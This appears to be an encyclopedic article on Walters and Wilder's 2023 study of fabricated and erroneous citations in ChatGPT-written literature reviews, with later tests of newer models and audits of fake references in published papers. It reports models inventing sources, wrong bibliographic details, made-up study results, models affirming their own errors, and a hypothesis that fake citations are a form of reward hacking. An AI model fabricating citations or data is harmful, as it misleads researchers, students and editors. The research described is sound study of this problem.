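Wilder and Walters's sociology data support their position well. Amazon's listings let them count books, which matter much more in sociology than in most of the natural sciences. A count based on journals alone would understate the output of a department whose members mainly write books. They still relied partly on the big databases, since CiteScore is calculated from Scopus.

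Their alternative also misses some work. It counts only articles that SocINDEX lists, so a zero in the file does not necessarily mean that a sociologist published nothing. Sociologists who write for other fields are the most likely to be undercounted. Wilder, for example, has published in *BioScience* and *Scientometrics*, which a sociology index might well leave out. This may not matter much for comparing large groups of sociologists, but it would be a serious problem for anyone using the file to judge an individual.

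### How the ChatGPT study came about

The ChatGPT study began with 636 citations from literature reviews that ChatGPT wrote, according to a 2023 *News Feature* from iSchools, an association of university information schools. Wilder and Walters then had to look up each work, record whether the citation had the right author, date and page numbers, and count the results. This was much like their earlier work compiling a publication list for 2,132 sociologists.

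Deciding whether a work exists is harder, because a failed search for a reference from ChatGPT could mean either that the work does not exist or that the database has a gap. In the study of later-life migration, Walters and Wilder knew that the papers were real, so a missing paper was a gap in the database.

Searching several databases helps to tell these apart. Suppose each of four databases lists 60% of real works and misses the other 40%. If the gaps are unrelated, the chance that a real work is missing from all four is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 2.6%. In practice the figure would be higher, because the gaps are partly related: an obscure book chapter is likely to be missing from many databases at once. The low overlap that Walters and Wilder found in 2003 is why searching one database is not enough and why adding more is worthwhile.

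Neither Wilder nor Walters seems to have explained publicly how the study began. Judging from their earlier work, they most likely saw ChatGPT as a new source of references and checked it the way they had been looking up publications together for twenty years.

It is not known whether Wilder or Walters proposed the study of ChatGPT's citations, though there are some signs that Walters took the lead. His name comes first on the article, and in the same year he published, without Wilder, a comparison of 16 programs designed to detect AI-generated writing. But the order of names may only reflect whose field the article belonged to, since Wilder has mostly been listed first on their joint work in sociology and Walters on their work about libraries and databases. The comparison of detection programs could as easily have grown out of the citation study as led to it.

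## Checking the references ChatGPT produced in 2023

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked whether each work ChatGPT cited existed and, if it did, whether ChatGPT had the details right. They used "citation" to mean an entry in the list at the end of a paper, not a mention in the text. They called a reference to a nonexistent work a fabricated citation, and a wrong detail in a reference to a real work, such as its date or page numbers, a substantive citation error.

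Six earlier studies, five of them in medicine, had counted ChatGPT's fabricated citations. Of the 732 citations in those studies, 51% referred to works that did not exist. Walters and Wilder covered a much wider range of subjects and gave the same assignments to two versions of ChatGPT.

### How they checked the citations

Wilder and her co-author chose 42 topics typical of first-year composition courses at American universities, including the original purpose of Stonehenge, the health effects of e-cigarettes, and the economic effects of Brexit. For each topic, they opened a new conversation and used the same prompt, which told ChatGPT to act as an academic researcher and write a paper of about 2,000 words citing at least five scholarly sources. They ran every prompt in the first week of April 2023 on both GPT-3.5, the free version, and GPT-4, which had come out in March and required a subscription.

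ChatGPT never finished a paper in one response, so Wilder and her co-author typed "Please continue" until the paper was complete. They ignored anything it added after the first bibliography. The resulting 84 papers, none longer than 1,400 words, contained 636 citations. Twelve of the GPT-3.5 papers cited fewer than the five works requested.

They then searched for every cited work in Google, Google Scholar, Amazon, PubMed, Scopus, WorldCat, publishers' websites and other sources. They counted a work as real if they found a match or near-match for both its title and its authors. If ChatGPT put a real article in the wrong journal, they recorded an error rather than a fabrication. Before classifying a work as fabricated, they also browsed the journal issue where it should have appeared, which is a stronger check than another database search because a journal issue has a complete list of contents.

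For each real work, they recorded any mistakes in the author names, title, date, journal, publisher, volume, issue or page numbers. They counted formatting mistakes separately, most of which were misplaced capital letters. Formatting mistakes were about as common in real citations as in fabricated ones, so a reader could not use formatting to tell the two apart.

### What they found

GPT-4 fabricated a much smaller share of its citations than GPT-3.5. The table gives the percentage fabricated, with the number of citations in parentheses:

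| Type of work | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All works | 55% (222) | 18% (414) |
| Articles | 73% (128) | 18% (255) |
| Books | 23% (78) | 8% (126) |
| Book chapters | 70% (10) | 70% (23) |
| Websites | 50% (6) | 10% (10) |

GPT-4's rate of fabricated citations was two thirds lower than GPT-3.5's, but the number per paper was only about 40% lower because GPT-4 wrote longer reference lists. It averaged 9.9 citations per paper, compared with 5.3 for GPT-3.5. A typical GPT-4 paper therefore had about 1.8 fabricated citations and a typical GPT-3.5 paper about 2.9.

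GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every type of work except book chapters, where each model fabricated 70% of its citations. The numbers are small, so the exact match is partly a coincidence, but chapters made up about 6% of GPT-4's citations and more than a fifth of its fabrications. Sometimes the whole book was fictional too. Fabricated articles nearly always named a real journal, which made them look more believable.

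Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had at least one substantive error. Most of the errors were in numbers. GPT-3.5 gave the wrong volume, issue or pages for 34% of articles and chapters, and GPT-4 for 13%. Wrong years were also common, sometimes because ChatGPT gave the date an older work went online.

These percentages have different denominators, since the error rates leave out the fabricated citations. To find the share of all citations that were both real and free of substantive errors, multiply the number of real works by the share without errors:

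- GPT-3.5: 101 × 0.57 ≈ 58 of 222 citations, or 26%
- GPT-4: 340 × 0.76 ≈ 258 of 414 citations, or 62%

So nearly three quarters of GPT-3.5's citations, and more than a third of GPT-4's, would have needed correcting or deleting.

### Limits of the design

Walters and Wilder used one prompt and ran it once per topic on each version. ChatGPT can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a second run would have produced a somewhat different list. The prompt also required sources, which left little room for ChatGPT to reply that it had none. One GPT-3.5 paper did include a note that its references were samples and did not represent actual sources.

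Another complication is that the 636 citations came from only 84 papers. Citations in the same paper share a topic and a single run, so they are likely to be good or bad together. Statisticians allow for this with a quantity called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of citations per paper, and ρ measures how alike the citations within a paper are, from 0 (no more alike than any others) to 1 (all the same). Dividing the number of citations by the design effect gives the number of independent citations that would be equally informative. If ρ were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, GPT-3.5's 222 citations would be as informative as about 119 independent ones, and GPT-4's 414 as about 149. The margin of error would grow from roughly 7 to 9 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and from 4 to 6 for GPT-4. These wider margins are still far too small to explain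 the 37-point gap between the versions, but they are a good reason not to read much into the figures for chapters or websites.

The choice of topics probably improved ChatGPT's results. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) closely followed the 2023 prompts but varied how well known the subject was. They asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, for reviews of research on three mental disorders. It fabricated 6% of its citations on major depression, which is heavily studied, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. Specialist topics might have produced worse results in 2023 as well.

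Walters and Wilder found every cited work at least broadly relevant to its paper, but they did not check whether it supported the claim attached to it. The 62% for GPT-4 is therefore an upper limit on the share of its citations that a careful writer could have used unchanged. They also noticed that five of the "literature reviews" were written up as original studies with made-up methods and results, and one included made-up regression coefficients and *p* values.

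### Why ChatGPT fabricates citations

Other researchers had suggested that ChatGPT fabricates citations because it only predicts the next word from statistical patterns. Walters and Wilder doubted this because they would then have expected all of its citations to be wrong. They suggested instead that the software might try to recognize citations and copy them exactly, and that fabrications appear when it fails to recognize one. They offered this explanation tentatively, based on their experience with ChatGPT rather than a test of how it works.

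A model trained on thousands of mentions of a famous book can learn to predict its title and author word for word, with no special treatment of citations. Their objection depends on the mistaken assumption that a system can't reproduce a citation exactly by predicting it. The model has trouble with works that rarely appear in its training data.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, explains this more fully, tracing false statements to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns the patterns of a huge body of text. Spelling follows patterns, so models rarely get it wrong, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model at this stage to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models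 Must Hallucinate* (2023) contained an early version of this result and gave references to nonexistent articles as an example of the problem.

Page numbers are like birthdays in this respect. The theory fits the 2023 results quite well, since errors in numbers were the most common and obscure book chapters fared worse than whole books. It also fits the difference between depression and the less studied disorders. But none of these studies measured how often the works appeared in the training text, so the explanation is plausible but unproven.

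Later training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with probability p of guessing correctly then expects p points from a guess and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. If a wrong answer cost c points, a guess would be worth:

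p − c(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). With a penalty of one point, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two models on a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, because it declined to answer the other 52%. Ranking the models by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first.

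In discussing ChatGPT's confident tone, Walters and Wilder noted that OpenAI trained it to repeat behavior that people rated highly, and that people tend to prefer confident answers. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) extends this idea to references. A fake citation seems as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up, so training on people's preferences may reward both. If so, making models larger will not solve the problem on its own.

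### Later tests of newer models

Across all three disorders, Linardon and colleagues found that GPT-4o had fabricated 35 of 176 citations (20%) in June 2025, and that 77 (44%) were real and fully accurate. In their abstract, they put the share that was fabricated or inaccurate at nearly two thirds, but these counts give 56%. GPT-4o appeared to do worse than GPT-4 had two years earlier, but Linardon and colleagues asked for at least 20 citations per review instead of five. They also counted a wrong digital object identifier (DOI), a code that links to an article, as an error. This was the most common error they found, and Walters and Wilder had not included it in their error rates.

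In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026) turned 70 recommendations from orthopedic guidelines into questions. Five medical students each put all 70 to ChatGPT-5 in early 2026 and received 2,736 references in total. By their count, 7.13% were fabricated and 49.34% were correct in every detail. ChatGPT could search the web, but the students did not control or record when it did. The results therefore show what an ordinary user might get, but not how much of the accuracy came from searching rather than from the model itself.

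Only 28 of the 350 responses (8%) had a reference list with no mistakes. If errors were spread at random, a list of eight references, each with a 49% chance of being correct, would be perfect only about 0.3% of the time. Some responses were evidently much better than others, and this clustering makes the 2023 percentages less precise.

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removing one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asking the models to supply it without searching the web. Across all 26 models, 55% of responses were fabricated. Among the five models released in 2026, 35% were fabricated and 32% were correct in every field checked.

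| Study | Model | Fabricated | Real and free of recorded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 55% | 26% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 18% | 62% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | 20% | 44% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | 7% | 49% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Five models released in 2026 | 35% | 32% |

The studies in this table used different tests for fabricated references, so a trend line through their results would be misleading. Bernstein and colleagues classed a study as fabricated if PubMed, a database of biomedical research, did not list it. By that rule, most of the 204 books in the 2023 study would count as fabricated even if they were real. Topaz and colleagues looked for a matching title, so a real paper cited with the wrong authors could still count as real. Walters and Wilder also required the authors to nearly match.

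That difference may also help explain why the typical errors seem to have changed. In 2023, GPT-4 got the authors wrong in only 6% of its citations to real works. In the 2026 test, the models named the right journal for 97% of the papers they identified but gave a correct author list for only 52%. In most of the incorrect lists, the first author was right and the rest were made up.

Refusals also make the models harder to compare. Claude Opus 4.8, made by Anthropic, had the lowest fabrication rate in the 2026 test, at 10%, but it declined to answer about half the time, and 21% of the answers it did give were fabricated. Declining is the right response when a model has no reliable reference to offer, and Kalai and colleagues want tests to reward it. But anyone comparing models needs both figures.

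In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, the closest thing to a direct comparison, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on newer systems. They sent the 2023 prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, although some other models still did. They classed the finding as "expired," meaning that by September 2026 the overall trend had fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect (a fifth of GPT-3.5's 55% is 11%).

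This is consistent with the much higher rates in the biomedical test, because a model can cite the best-known books when writing about Stonehenge, but filling a gap in a biomedical paper requires a particular kind of source, which the model may not have learned. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found that GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 together fabricated 28% of 300 references on neurocritical care, another medical specialty. The best current models seem to have mostly stopped fabricating references on broad essay topics, but specialists still have good reason to check.

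### Advice to users and editors

Walters and Wilder made their recommendations jointly, so none can be treated as Wilder's own position on AI. They mainly advised researchers to check every citation ChatGPT supplies and judge the quality of the cited work. They warned against asking ChatGPT to check the citations, because it often confirmed its mistakes as correct. A working link doesn't show that a citation is real either. Linardon and colleagues found that 21 of the 33 DOIs GPT-4o attached to fabricated citations led to real but unrelated articles.

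Walters and Wilder told instructors that fabricated works and wrong numbers in a reference list could help identify papers written by ChatGPT. A nonexistent source is still a good reason to question a student, but a list without one is now much weaker evidence that the student wrote the paper, because newer models can produce an accurate list on a typical essay topic. Walters and Wilder also hoped that students who knew about the problem would take more care over their own literature reviews.

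They suggested that developers treat citations differently from ordinary text. Replacing a word with a synonym may do no harm in a paragraph, but in a title it can stop a reader from finding the work. Topaz and colleagues similarly recommend that the software retrieve the full record from a database instead of leaving the model to fill in the details.

They wrote that editors and publishers might want to keep fabricated citations out of the scholarly literature. They cited another paper's suggestion that the problem was unlikely to affect the final versions of published articles and more likely to appear in preprints, which authors post online before peer review. That has not held up. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that an audit by Topaz's group found at least one fabricated reference in about one in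 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. By August 2025, the share of references they could not match to any known work had risen from its level before ChatGPT by 0.27 percentage points in PubMed Central and 0.21 in bioRxiv, a biology preprint archive. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of the nonexistent references remained in the journal version.

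The two audits produced very different figures. Zhao and colleagues estimate that there were about 8,100 fabricated references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone, while Topaz's group identified 4,046 in a little over three years of its open-access papers. Topaz's group counted individual references that it flagged as fabricated, so it probably missed many. Zhao's figure is a statistical estimate, which would also include references that became harder to match for some other reason. Neither audit can establish that a language model produced any particular reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate manipulation are other possible causes.

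Smaller counts in computing research show a similar trend. In *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe found nearly 300 papers with at least one nonexistent reference at three leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, reports that confirmed cases at one major conference rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Newer models may fabricate a smaller share of their references, but far more researchers now use them, and many evidently skip the check that Walters and Wilder recommended.
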